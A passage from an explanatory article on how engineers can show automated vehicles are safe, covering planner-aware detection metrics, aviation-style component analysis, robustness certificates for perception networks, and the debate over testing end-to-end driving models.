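Suppose the planner would brake with 95% probability if the detector found the pedestrian, but only 5% if the detector missed them. D is then 2.65. If missing the ten parked cars reduces the probability of braking from 2% to 1%, D is only 0.004, so the score now reflects the greater danger of missing the pedestrian.

But a metric that counts detection errors only when they change the vehicle's plan also depends on the planner. A parked van can hide a pedestrian, so a careful planner slows down beside one. With that planner, missing the van changes the plan and counts as an error. A planner that ignores hidden pedestrians would drive past at the same speed whether or not the van was detected, so the metric would not count the miss. If the planner ignored pedestrians altogether, a detector that never found any could still get a perfect score.

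A planner-aware score is therefore evidence about a detector and a planner together. Engineers have to measure it again when they change either, which loses some of the benefit of testing parts separately, but they might catch a problem like the one in Tempe. Uber's system could sometimes predict that a pedestrian would cross mid-block if it had continuously classified the person as a pedestrian. With correct labels, it might have planned to brake instead of driving on as it did. The score would have shown the difference between the two plans, but only if the test recordings included someone pushing a bicycle across a road at night.

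### The comparison with aviation

Other industries rely on component evidence. Aviation regulators require catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be extremely improbable, which usually means less than one per billion flight hours. Mobileye has the same target. No aircraft manufacturer flies a billion hours to demonstrate it. Engineers start from the hazards to the whole aircraft, derive requirements for each system, and calculate the risk from the failure rates of parts. They also analyse shared causes of failure and test the assembled systems on the ground and in flight.

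These industries added system-level analysis because component evidence had proved insufficient. According to Leveson, the US defence community first applied standard safety engineering to its complex new systems, including early missiles. It noticed problems with interfaces and interactions too late to prevent many losses and near misses. Aviation's methods still fail occasionally. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, a faulty sensor reading led the flight-control software to push the nose down, as it was designed to do. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react within seconds, much as Uber relied on its operator.

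The comparison holds well for a car's brakes, wiring and computers, because engineers can specify what these should do and many of their failures are random events with known rates. It also holds for many interfaces. For example, engineers could have found the conflict between the two radars in Tempe, or the discarded positions, by examining how the systems were connected.

The comparison with aircraft software is weaker for learned parts. Aircraft software developers have to trace each requirement to the code and to tests, but nobody can write a complete requirement for recognising a pedestrian in an image. Pitale and colleagues examined two standard methods, failure mode and effects analysis and fault trees. The first lists how each part can fail and what would follow, and the second works backwards from an accident to combinations of causes. Both assume clear boundaries between parts,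 distinct failures and traceable causes, whereas an entire end-to-end model would appear in a conventional fault tree as a single box.

Pitale and colleagues adapted both methods by dividing an end-to-end design into elements such as its encoder, trajectory planner and training data. They rated each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplied the ratings. Imaginary obstacles caused by reduced numerical precision scored 9 × 7 × 4 = 252, which tied for the highest score. These scores help engineers decide where to add safeguards, but they are based on expert judgement and cannot replace the measured failure rates in an aircraft calculation.

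Aviation engineers can write down much of what they assume about other traffic, because controllers keep airliners apart and trained pilots follow published procedures. Engineers of automated vehicles can assume less about a pedestrian, who may stop, run or turn back when the car brakes. Interface analysis can establish that the planner receives the pedestrian's position in time and in the right units, but engineers have to run the complete stack in closed loop to find out whether the plan works when the pedestrian reacts to it.

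## Robustness certificates for perception networks

Pedestrian recognition is hard to specify, but one simple requirement is that the answer should stay the same when the image barely changes. Neural networks often violate even this requirement. Someone who knows a network's parameters can usually change its answer with an alteration to the image that is too small for people to notice.

A robustness certificate proves that no such change exists within a stated distance of one image. If f is the network, x the image and ε the distance, then

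f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Researchers mostly measure the distance with either the maximum norm, which is the largest change in any single pixel value, or the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared changes. A limit on the Euclidean norm allows a large change in a few pixels or a tiny change in all of them. Engineers can't test every image within either distance. A colour image of 224×224 pixels has 150,528 values, and moving each one up or down by one grey level gives 2 to the power of 150,528 images.

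### Bound propagation

Bound propagation uses the network's parameters to calculate a range that the output cannot leave. Consider a network with one input x, the brightness of a pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, and two neurons. Each is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative results with zero:

h₁ = max(0, 2x − 0.5)
h₂ = max(0, 2x − 1)
y = h₁ − h₂ − 0.2

The network reports a pedestrian if y is positive. In the photograph, x is 0.5 and y is 0.3. To prove that the network reports the pedestrian for every x from 0.4 to 0.6, an engineer can push the whole interval through the network:

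1. 2x − 0.5 lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and so does h₁.
2. 2x − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.2.
3. y is at least 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1 and at most 0.7 − 0 − 0.2 = 0.5.

The lower bound is negative, so the proof fails. But the network is stable, since y actually stays between 0.1 and 0.3. The bound is too low because the calculation combined the lowest h₁, which requires x = 0.4, with the highest h₂, which requires x = 0.6.

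One remedy is to split the interval at 0.5. The same calculation then gives a lower bound of 0.1 on each half, which proves the claim. Another is to write the bounds in terms of x instead of as fixed numbers. Between 0.4 and 0.6, h₂ never exceeds the straight line x − 0.4, so y is at least (2x − 0.5) − (x − 0.4) − 0.2 = x − 0.3, which is at least 0.1. CROWN, a leading family of methods, bounds every neuron with such lines. Its best-known version, α,β-CROWN, also splits the problem into cases.

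In a network with many layers, the pessimism accumulates and the number of cases can grow exponentially. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, found that simple interval bounds can be quite weak for ordinary networks but tight for suitably trained ones.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box, so it also works for networks that are too large for bound propagation. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to every pixel value, run the network on many noisy copies of the image, and take the most common answer. This vote does not change for any image within a Euclidean distance of

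R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise. pA is a lower limit on the probability that the network gives the winning answer for a noisy copy, and pB is an upper limit on the same probability for the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33.

The formula works because changing the image by a small distance d shifts its noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new distributions mostly overlap. If pA is 0.99, the probability of the winning answer can fall no lower than Φ(2.33 − d/σ). With σ = 0.25, this lower bound reaches 50% when d is 0.58, so R is 0.58.

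By the rule of three, an engineer needs about 300 noisy copies, all producing the same answer, to show with 95% confidence that pA is at least 0.99. Showing that pA is at least 0.9999 takes about 30,000 copies and raises R only to 0.93. The certificate applies only to the vote, not to the original network's answer on a single image.

### What a radius of 0.58 covers

On a 224×224 colour image with values from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.58 allows one value to change by 148 grey levels out of 255. If every value changes by the same amount, each can change by at most 0.58/√150,528 = 0.0015, or less than half a grey level.

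A haze that brightens the whole image by 25 grey levels changes it by a distance of 38, about 65 times the certified radius. Certifying that distance at pA = 0.99 would require noise with a standard deviation sixteen times the full range from black to white. Glare that brightens a tenth of the image by half that range changes it by a distance of 61. An image of something unusual, such as a person in a dinosaur costume, may not be close to any image the engineers certified.

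Engineers also cannot solve the problem by proving stability over a larger distance. Suppose a distant pedestrian covers 20×50 pixels, and replacing the person with background changes those pixels' values by 0.3 on average. The distance between the two images is about 16. A radius large enough to cover the haze would therefore also include the image of the same street without the pedestrian, for which the network should give a different answer.

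### Results in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools performed on 3,373 problems in the main track. α,β-CROWN came first and solved 94% of them. The table shows its results on five sets of image problems. Each problem had a time limit of roughly 100 seconds to 20 minutes on a computer with one graphics processor.

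| Network | Parameters | Change allowed | Proved stable | Found unstable | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | One pixel up to the whole image | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Vision transformers | About 70,000 | 1 grey level per value | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 1 to 15 grey levels per value | 0 | 36 | 45 |
| Indoor object classifiers | 0.5 to 7.4 million | Tiny camera movements | 93 | 6 | 100 |
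| Simplified YOLO object detector | Not stated | Small changes to pixel values | 66 | 0 | 72 |

The number of parameters alone does not determine how hard a proof is. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its cases allowed only a single pixel to change. The best traffic-sign classifier recognised 96% of German signs correctly, yet no tool could prove any sign classifier stable in even one case.

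Networks trained to be certifiable are less accurate. One of the best correctly classified 83.5% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32 photographs in ten classes. For 66.0% of the images, its answer was provably correct even if each pixel value changed by up to two grey levels. A network trained for changes of up to eight grey levels classified 57.2% correctly and was provably correct on 35.5% under those changes. Across six such networks, 5% of 60,000 attempted proofs were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

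The tools can also be wrong. In the main track, α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect result and another tool gave 94. Vibecheck, the runner-up, gave none, although its developers had the AI system Claude write it in two months. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round every result, and the rounding can matter when an output is very close to the limit.

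Driving needs more than a class for a whole image. Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, built a segmentation network whose scores cannot change faster than the image does. If the winning class leads by 0.2, for example, no change smaller than 0.2/√2 = 0.14 can alter the answer. They compared this with randomized smoothing on 1024×1024 street images:

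| Euclidean distance | Method | Pixels guaranteed correct | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Network with limited rate of change | 81.8% | About 0.1 s |
| 0.1 | Randomized smoothing | 83.1% | 62 s |
| 0.17 | Network with limited rate of change | 77.3% | About 0.1 s |
| 0.17 | Randomized smoothing | 84.8% | 63 s |

A certificate that takes a tenth of a second to compute is almost fast enough for a moving car. But a change of distance 0.1, spread evenly over such a large image, alters each pixel by only a seventieth of a grey level. The 18.2% of pixels without a guarantee are about 190,000 per image, enough to contain a pedestrian. Engineers can certify the most important pixels separately, as Massena and colleagues did for polyps in medical images. At a distance of 0.1, Massena and colleagues could guarantee only that the network would miss at most 61% of the polyp pixels.

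Object detectors are harder to certify because they output a variable number of boxes, and later steps remove boxes with low confidence or that duplicate others. According to *LipSSD* (2026), formal verification is not yet applicable to large detection models. The YOLO detector in the competition processed images of just 52×52 pixels, and the tools only had to prove that at least one box would still show the right object. *VerifIoU* (2024) certifies the position of a single box around a runway and leaves the removal of duplicates to future work. A variant of randomized smoothing can certify both the positions and classes of boxes. *COMMIT* (2024) certifies multi-sensor detectors against changes to the scene itself by calculating the smallest possible overlap between the predicted and true 3D boxes.

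*Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) used attacks instead of proofs to evaluate lidar detectors and found that their robustness was low even for objects near the vehicle.

Guarantees can also disappear abruptly as the allowed perturbation grows. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) examined whether perturbing dashcam images could make a network violate common-sense rules it had previously satisfied. The method ruled this out in 97% of cases at the smallest of five perturbation sizes, 83% at the third, 6% at the fourth and none at the fifth. Some of this decline may come from looser bounds, since a failed proof does not show that the network would fail.

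Perception networks can have millions or billions of parameters, and Watson and colleagues write that verification generally works only for networks of modest size. Smoothing and specially built networks avoid this limit, but so far they certify robustness only to input changes much smaller than those weather causes.

### From a stable output to a safe vehicle

Suppose a certificate proves that a detector gives the same output for every image close to one photograph of a pedestrian by a parked van. To conclude anything about the vehicle, engineers still need to know whether that output is correct, whether the car will encounter similar images, how the detector behaves over many frames, and how its output affects the car's plan.

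A network that classifies every image as "empty road" would receive a robustness certificate at any perturbation size, because its output never changes. Certified accuracy counts only correct outputs, so measuring it requires labeled images. A car could compute certificates while driving, but without labels for the images it captures, the certificates would show only that similar images would get the same output.

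Certificates for 10,000 test photographs cover only a sample of the images the car will encounter. If the network received a correct certificate for every photograph, the rule of three would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.03% of new images from the same source would lack one. This is the same statistical argument used for ordinary test results, and it also depends on whether the photographs resemble what the car will encounter on the road.

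Each certificate also covers far less camera movement than occurs between one frame and the next in a moving car. For the indoor classifiers in the competition, the tools had to cover camera movements of a hundredth of a millimetre in either direction, or rotations of 0.00025 degrees. A car travelling at 40 km/h moves a hundredth of a millimetre in about a millionth of a second. Covering one metre of movement through a single scene would take 50,000 such certificates. In Tempe, Uber's system kept changing its classification of the woman as the car approached. Certificates for the individual frames would not have ruled this out, because they would not have covered the changes between frames.

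However, the simple braking system described earlier needs only one correct detection out of ten, so it could still brake in time even if its perception network failed to qualify for many certificates.

Finally, a certificate may concern a quantity that matters little to the plan. Suppose it guarantees that a predicted box is at most half a metre too far away. For a car 4.5 metres long, the predicted and true boxes share at least 80% of their combined length, but for a pedestrian 0.6 metres deep, they may share only 9%. In the running example, the automated car stops with about half a metre to spare, so if the planner brakes only as hard as necessary, the error in metres matters more than the overlap. *VerifIoU* leaves open the distance and overlap at which engineers should expect a detection to be stable.

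### Failures that testing can miss

Despite these gaps, certificates can exclude failures that ordinary testing is unlikely to find. The competition included 60 artificial problems, some with failures that the designers had hidden from standard search methods. SuperSimple, a basic tool that uses such a search, found none of these failures, while α,β-CROWN found 45. An unsuccessful search for failures is therefore weak evidence that none exist.

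Certificates are most useful where engineers can describe the possible changes to an image exactly. For example, a proof that allows one pixel to take any value would cover a pixel that is stuck on black or white. When a tool instead finds a counterexample, as it did for most of the traffic signs, developers can use that image to improve the network.

A certificate can also supply the bound that a perception contract needs, by proving that the output stays within the tolerable range for all images in a set, not only for samples. One set of competition problems comes close to this. A generator network produces small road images from five inputs, one for the distance to a vehicle and four that vary the surroundings. A second network uses the image to estimate that distance. The tools had to prove or disprove that the estimate stays within a given range when the five inputs vary slightly. The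 best tools proved this in 8 of 21 cases and found counterexamples in 12.

This reduces the problem from thousands of pixel values to five inputs, and every image in the set looks roughly like a road. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it does not cover a low sun if the generator never produces one.

### Certifying an end-to-end driver

Bound propagation needs only a network's parameters, a set of inputs and a limit on the output, so engineers can apply it to a network that turns images directly into steering commands as well as to a module in a larger stack. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) verified such an image-to-steering network using about 600 times fewer input variables than the image has.

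In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) went further and linked the bounds to whether a car stays in its lane. They used the CARLA driving simulator, where the car had one camera and a constant speed of 20 mph, and the networks controlled only the steering. The largest network had 101,888 ReLU neurons, slightly fewer than a network based on PilotNet, an end-to-end design from 2016. For each of two roads, they trained one network only in clear weather and another in clear weather, in fog, at night and in low sun.

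They rendered the same view in clear weather and in fog, then defined every blend of the two images:

x(s) = x_clear + s(x_fog − x_clear), with s from 0 to 1

The tool then had to handle only one number, s, instead of thousands of pixels. Ghalan and colleagues divided the range of s into 16 parts and used CROWN to calculate how far the steering could deviate from the network's steering in clear weather. They repeated this at regular points along the road, including 133 on the urban route, and did the same for night and low sun. Each combination of network and condition took a few minutes.

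To relate steering to safety, they used the car's geometry. The car had 0.67 metres to spare on each side of its lane. A constant steering error Δδ, in radians, moves it sideways by

y = v²T²Δδ / (2L)

where v is the speed, T is how long the error lasts and L is the distance between the axles. With T = 1.85 seconds, an error of 0.84 degrees uses up the whole margin. They certified a network for a condition if the condition could not shift its average steering along the road by more than that.

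| | Car stayed in lane | Car left lane |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | 5 | 0 |
| Not certified | 2 | 5 |

The table omits clear weather, for which the certificate is trivial. In both cases where the network drove safely without a certificate, the calculation allowed the strength of the fog or darkness to vary along the road in the most harmful way, but it did not vary this way in the simulated drives. The method never certified a network that then left its lane, but there were only 12 comparisons, and the researchers chose T using the highway drives.

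In one of the five successes, the urban network certified for low sun drifted 2.19 feet from the lane centre, equal to the full margin to two decimal places. The certificate limits only how much low sun changes the network's steering, and this network had already drifted 1.30 feet in clear weather.

Two of the correct refusals also reveal a weakness. On the urban road, the network trained only in clear weather left its lane on every lap in fog and in low sun. But its calculated average error at the full strength of these conditions was only 69% and 37% of the limit, respectively. Ghalan and colleagues attribute the failures to intermediate strengths, where the error rose to 101% and 187%. However, the simulated laps used the full-strength conditions, so this cannot explain the failures. More likely, errors to the left and right cancelled out in the average. A car that leaves its lane on the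 left in one bend and on the right in the next can have an average steering error of zero.

The bound on the steering at each point is mathematically proven, but the step from average steering to staying in the lane is not. Testing the worst single frame instead did not solve this, because it rejected networks that drove well.

The blends may also be unrealistic, since an image halfway between clear weather and fog does not necessarily look like light fog. Ghalan and colleagues first tried a physical formula for fog. Its images looked fairly similar to the simulator's fog, but the network reacted far more strongly to them. The team left out rain because it changes randomly from frame to frame, which a blend of two fixed images cannot represent.

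## The claim that end-to-end models can only be tested as black boxes

To limit how far fog could change a car's steering, Ghalan and colleagues had to use the driving network's internal parameters. Yet a common objection to end-to-end driving is that engineers can test such networks only from the outside. The full argument has four steps:

1. A pure end-to-end model has no parts with specifications of their own.
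2. Without such parts, engineers cannot verify any component.
3. They can therefore only feed the model inputs and check its outputs.
4. Tests of this kind cannot establish a low enough crash rate before release.

If all of this is true, no developer can show before release that a pure end-to-end model is safe enough.

### Who makes the argument

Most critics defend only some of these steps. In August 2026, Waymo wrote that a model that turns raw pixels directly into steering commands risks "black box failures" because it is hard to understand how the model reaches its decisions. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems had not met the company's safety bar at its scale of operation. His claim is about how safe the systems are rather than how engineers can test them. Neither the post nor the interview gives test results.

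Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* says that Waymo's engineers know what each module should do, so they can check separately whether the perception module has found every object in a scene. It also quotes Waymo's co-CEO, Dmitri Dolgov, calling a single monolithic model "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale.

Two Mobileye executives, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, come closest to making the complete argument. *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016) argues that showing an end-to-end system fails with a probability below ε requires at least on the order of 1/ε examples, while a modular system can need far fewer. *Are we on the edge of a "ChatGPT moment" for autonomous driving?* (2023) adds that regulators could not dictate an end-to-end system's exact behaviour and that engineers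 could not correct one mistake without risking others. It also cites a live demonstration in which Tesla's software went roughly an hour between failures. That was a much earlier system, and Tesla has since carried passengers in Austin with nobody at the wheel.

Koopman has a narrower objection. In *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, Yoshida quotes him as calling end-to-end learning "seductive" but "dangerous for safety". He wants a layer in the middle of the network that people can "wiretap" to see what is going on, and engineers could still train the whole network end to end. Mauricio Muñoz of the research centre AI Sweden told Yoshida that with an end-to-end model, finding where something went wrong becomes "just short of impossible".

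In a July 2026 Reuters report by Shirouzu, Nissan's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, calls Wayve's system the "most advanced" but finds it difficult to see how it makes decisions. Nissan has no commercial reason to exaggerate this problem, because it has invested in Wayve and plans to sell a van with Wayve's software.

### What "end-to-end" means

The argument applies to pure end-to-end models, but few companies that use the term "end-to-end" describe their systems as pure. Guan and colleagues call the term "increasingly overloaded" because many recent systems described as end-to-end also represent objects, maps or occupied space.

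Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo, quoted in Understanding AI, says that "end-to-end" describes how engineers train a network, not how they build it. During training, an error in the driving plan produces corrections to every parameter, back to the sensor inputs. A network with separate modules can learn this way. In Waymo's model, corrections flow back from the trajectory generator to an encoder that combines the sensor data and to a vision-language model that interprets unusual scenes. Bosch also keeps separate blocks for perception, fusion and planning, and can train them together.

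Axios lists Tesla, Wayve and the self-driving truck developer Waabi as companies whose networks turn sensor data directly into steering commands, but the companies' own descriptions are less clear-cut. In its launch announcement, reproduced in Self Drive News' *Waabi Driver Unveiled*, Waabi describes its stack as modular, with readable intermediate outputs. Wayve's published diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", according to Understanding AI, and Shirouzu reports that Wayve's system produces a safety map and identifies safe paths. Tesla comes closest to a purely end-to-end design, but its engineers can also prompt the network to output objects and road boundaries.

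Understanding AI suspects that both sides exaggerate their differences. Investors gave Wayve $1 billion in 2024 partly because it promised a radical break with companies like Waymo, and optimism about self-driving has raised Tesla's share price. Mobileye has a similar interest in emphasizing the differences. In *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a presentation for investors, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz contrast the company's approach with Tesla's. But in 2025 Mobileye described its architecture as a blend of end-to-end learning and purpose-built algorithms.

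Engineers can write lasting specifications for a module, however, only if its outputs have a fixed meaning, such as the distance to a pedestrian. If an encoder passes a list of learned numbers to a planner, retraining the two together can change what those numbers mean, and a specification written before the retraining would then no longer apply.

### Learned modules are opaque too

Koopman made this point about perception modules years before end-to-end driving became popular. In IEEE Spectrum's *Why AI Makes It Hard to Prove That Self-Driving Cars Are Safe*, he explains that someone who looks inside a model trained to recognise stop signs finds only statistical numbers. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner note that the requirements for such software are implicit in its training data. Engineers supply labelled examples instead of a written rule.

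Dividing a stack into learned modules produces several smaller black boxes. Waymo once used separate models to detect pedestrians, track cars and read traffic lights. It says this "modular spaghetti" becomes unmaintainable at scale, and it now favours fewer, larger models.

Smaller black boxes are still easier to test because they give engineers more outputs to check. If a street scene contains 100 objects, a detector gives 100 outputs that engineers can compare with the labels, while a pure end-to-end model gives one driving plan. If the plan is to continue straight past ten parked cars, engineers cannot tell from it whether the model detected any of them, which could matter the next time one pulls out.

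### What access to the network adds

A developer can examine a model's parameters, training data and internal calculations, which a black-box tester cannot see. Suppose engineers want to know which pixels most affect the steering in one 224×224 colour image. Without access to the parameters, they would have to change each of the 150,528 values separately and run the network each time. With the parameters, they can calculate all these effects in a single backward pass, which takes about as much computing as a few ordinary runs. They can then change the image in the direction that most disturbs the steering and find failures that random changes would almost never produce.

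Testers can also search the training data. If it contains only three examples of someone pushing a bicycle across a road at night, they know to test that situation next, even though the model has no bicycle detector.

Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, argues in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that the black-box criticism was reasonable five or ten years ago but that engineers now have good tools for understanding these networks. Kendall considers it naive to expect that engineers could ever trace a decision to a single line of code. That is probably right, but a safety argument needs a limit on how often the car will do something dangerous, and knowing which pixels influenced one decision does not provide that limit.

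Proofs about a network's parameters can set limits on its behaviour, but so far only for small networks or small changes to the input. Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* describes such verification as too computationally demanding for a whole autonomous vehicle. The claim that end-to-end models can only be tested as black boxes is therefore false, but most of the evidence about a large model will still come from its behaviour.

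### What testing can establish before release

Black-box testing can be done in simulation, without waiting for crashes on the road. Stanford HAI describes researchers who use algorithms to search a simulator for situations in which the car crashes. In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) accept that road testing would take billions of miles, and instead propose running selected scenarios in simulation.

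Simulating rare encounters can greatly reduce the amount of testing, however the driving software is structured. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead of the car once in 100,000 miles, and the developer wants to show with 95% confidence that the car hits one less than once in 100 million miles. On the road, this would take 300 million miles without such a collision. In a simulator, 3,000 of these encounters without a collision would show that the car hits fewer than one in 1,000 of these pedestrians. Multiplying that rate by the rate of encounters gives the required limit. The calculation depends on a realistic simulator and covers only one type of collision, but it does not require a separate pedestrian detector.

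A modular stack also needs whole-system tests, as the mathematics in the 2016 Mobileye paper shows. The paper's upper bound on the probability that the whole system fails is twice the sum of the modules' failure probabilities, plus the probability that the system fails even though every module works. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that this last probability is close to zero, and give a sudden tyre explosion as an example of such a failure. But Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses because of how a new prediction method interacted with an existing feature. Engineers would again need billions of hours of testing to show that such failures occur less than once in a billion hours.

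Waymo's system has readable intermediate outputs, and the company tests it over tens of billions of simulated miles. Yet Waymo says that there is no substitute for driving without a human driver, and that such driving reveals situations that simulation and supervised driving may miss. So the difficulty of establishing a very low crash rate before release also applies to Waymo's design. A modular developer can avoid this difficulty only with a compositional argument that covers interactions between components, and the calculations published so far cover much simpler cases than an automated city taxi.

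### The developers' case

Companies that favour end-to-end training argue that the interfaces between modules also cause failures. Elluswamy says modular systems have "leaky abstractions", because perception cannot pass every detail and uncertainty in the camera images to the planner. In a 2025 post on X, reproduced by the blog qwagrox, Elluswamy concedes that modular systems may be easier to debug at first but calls the interface between perception, prediction and planning "ill-defined".

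Elluswamy gives the example of a Tesla that encounters a large puddle. A programmer could write one rule for avoiding puddles and another for staying out of the oncoming lane. But which rule should take priority depends on how large the puddle is, whether a car is coming, and whether the Tesla could detect one from far enough away. An engineer would have to anticipate that the planner needs this information and define an output for each item. In an end-to-end model, training can determine which details matter.

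Wayve makes a similar argument about safety rules. Its vice president of AI, Vijay Badrinarayanan, told Reuters that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" in situations nobody predicted. Kendall also warns that combining hand-written rules with a learned stack can produce "the worst of both worlds". But he does not claim that more data will solve everything, and says the architecture must let Wayve build a robust safety case based on behaviour.

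Waabi's founder, Raquel Urtasun, told Autonomous Vehicle International that the traditional approach does not scale and that a black-box approach is not explainable or verifiable. Waabi now calls its product the only "interpretable and verifiable" end-to-end model. The chipmaker NVIDIA, another investor in Wayve, argues that separating perception from planning can limit how well a system handles unusual situations, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Alpamayo family of open AI models for autonomous vehicles*. NVIDIA says its Alpamayo models, which reason step by step, can make decisions in such situations easier to explain.

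These arguments give good reasons to expect better driving, but the published safety evidence is uneven:

- **Tesla** publishes collision rates, which Elluswamy cites as showing at least twice as many miles between collisions with its software as with manual driving. Most of those miles had a human supervisor. Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* reports that by mid-2026 Tesla had driven only 380,000 miles unsupervised. At the human rate that Waymo uses, one or two injury crashes would be expected over that distance.
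- **Wayve** has worked with the University of Warwick on a method for building safety arguments. It also takes part in DriveSafeAI, a British government-funded project on scenario generation, architecture, model evaluation and simulation, as Autonomous Vehicle International describes. Wayve says it has tested its system in hundreds of cities, but a count of cities is not a failure rate.
- **Waabi** has published a way to check its simulator. Tech Brew (2025) reports that the company recreates real drives in simulation and measures how far the truck's paths differ. In *A Scalable Approach to Safety* (2023), Waabi described its safety processes and promised a later safety case. Its safety page, *Redefining safety*, calls the system "fully interpretable" but gives no test results.
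- **NVIDIA** offers mostly evidence about process, including an accredited laboratory that inspects how customers integrate its safety products, according to NVIDIA. It also does not rely on the end-to-end model alone. TechDefused's *Nvidia at CES autonomous driving full stack push and Vera Rubin* describes a second, fully traceable stack that can take over.

Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at Warwick, told Reuters that end-to-end systems should be faster to develop but that neither technology is inherently safer. Warwick's work with Wayve gives it some connection to one side, but the published evidence does not contradict him.

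### Does end-to-end training need more data?

Critics often combine the argument about testing with a claim that end-to-end models need far more training data. These problems are separate, because a company could have enough data to train an excellent driving model and still be unable to show how good it is. Elluswamy says that Tesla's fleet can produce 500 years of driving data every day, from which the company selects unusual events. This data helps with training, but it does not give engineers a component they can write a specification for.

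The title and abstract of the 2016 Mobileye paper concern training, but its main proof is about testing. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua consider a crash that requires several things to go wrong together. For example, another vehicle must be in a dangerous position, and the detector must miss it:

P(crash) = P(dangerous position) × P(missed, given a dangerous position)

If a detector is no more likely to miss a vehicle in a dangerous position than any other vehicle, engineers can use its overall miss rate to calculate an upper limit on dangerous misses. Engineers may assume this because vehicles in dangerous positions are usually close and therefore easy to see. If one image in 1,000 contains such a vehicle, and the detector misses one vehicle in 10,000, it should miss a vehicle in a dangerous position in at most one image in 10 million.

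The reduction in required testing grows exponentially with the number of conditions. In the paper's example, three almost independent events each have a probability of about one in a million, so all three coincide with a probability of about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Engineers could establish each separate rate with a few million examples, whereas testing the combined rate directly would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ examples.

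Both assumptions can fail. A pedestrian behind a parked van is in danger partly because the van makes the person hard to see. The three events must also be almost independent. In the example, each can be at most 1.1 times as likely when the others have occurred. A correlation of only 0.01 would make each about 10,000 times as likely.

The proof also covers only the number of examples needed to measure the failure rates of finished modules, not the number needed to train them. For end-to-end training, the paper says only that the number is "likely" to be several orders of magnitude larger than for testing.

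*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) addresses training directly. It studies programs that reach an answer by applying the same function T times, as a language model does when it writes one word at a time. It compares a learner that sees only the final answers, as in end-to-end training, with one that also sees every intermediate step. The table shows how the number of examples each learner needs grows, leaving out factors that depend on the permitted error.

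| What limits the possible functions | Final answers only | Intermediate steps too |
|---|---|---|
| Their number, N | log N | log N |
| Their VC dimension, D | T × D | D × log T |
| Their Littlestone dimension, L | L × log T | At most L × log T |

The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the functions can label in every possible way. The Littlestone dimension is a stricter measure, the number of mistakes that a learner can be forced to make when examples arrive one at a time. For some sets of functions with a limited VC dimension, seeing the steps reduces the required data by almost a factor of T. If the Littlestone dimension is limited instead, the guarantees are about the same with or without the steps, though the steps can make it much easier to compute a solution.

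A driving stack differs from these programs because perception and planning are different functions. Joshi and colleagues report that when each step has its own function, the data required grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, T, whether or not the learner is shown the steps. Showing them therefore reduces the data required by at most a factor of about log T, which is small for a stack with four stages.

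In this theory, seeing the steps cannot make learning harder, because the learner can ignore them. But the theory assumes that the steps are correct and lead to the right answer. In a modular stack, engineers choose the steps, and they may choose badly. If a planner receives only boxes and labels, no amount of data will teach it to respond differently when a pedestrian is looking at a phone. An end-to-end model could learn this from examples. Either approach can therefore be better, depending on how well the engineers chose the interface.

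### The version that survives

It is true, however, that engineers cannot derive the crash rate of a pure end-to-end model from separate failure rates for perception, prediction and planning, because the model has no separate outputs for these stages. They can still divide the problem by situation, as in the example of 3,000 simulated pedestrians. But they cannot do what a modular system allows, which is to use a detector's correct labels on millions of harmless vehicles as evidence about how it will label the few dangerous ones. They also lose more of their earlier evidence when they retrain than developers of a modular system would.

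The lack of component failure rates matters more when the developer has to show a lower crash rate. For common injuries, a supervised fleet and a well-validated simulator may provide enough evidence without component rates. For deaths, and even more for Mobileye's target of one per billion hours, lacking them is a serious disadvantage, although a modular developer benefits from having them only if it can show that the parts fail almost independently and interact safely.

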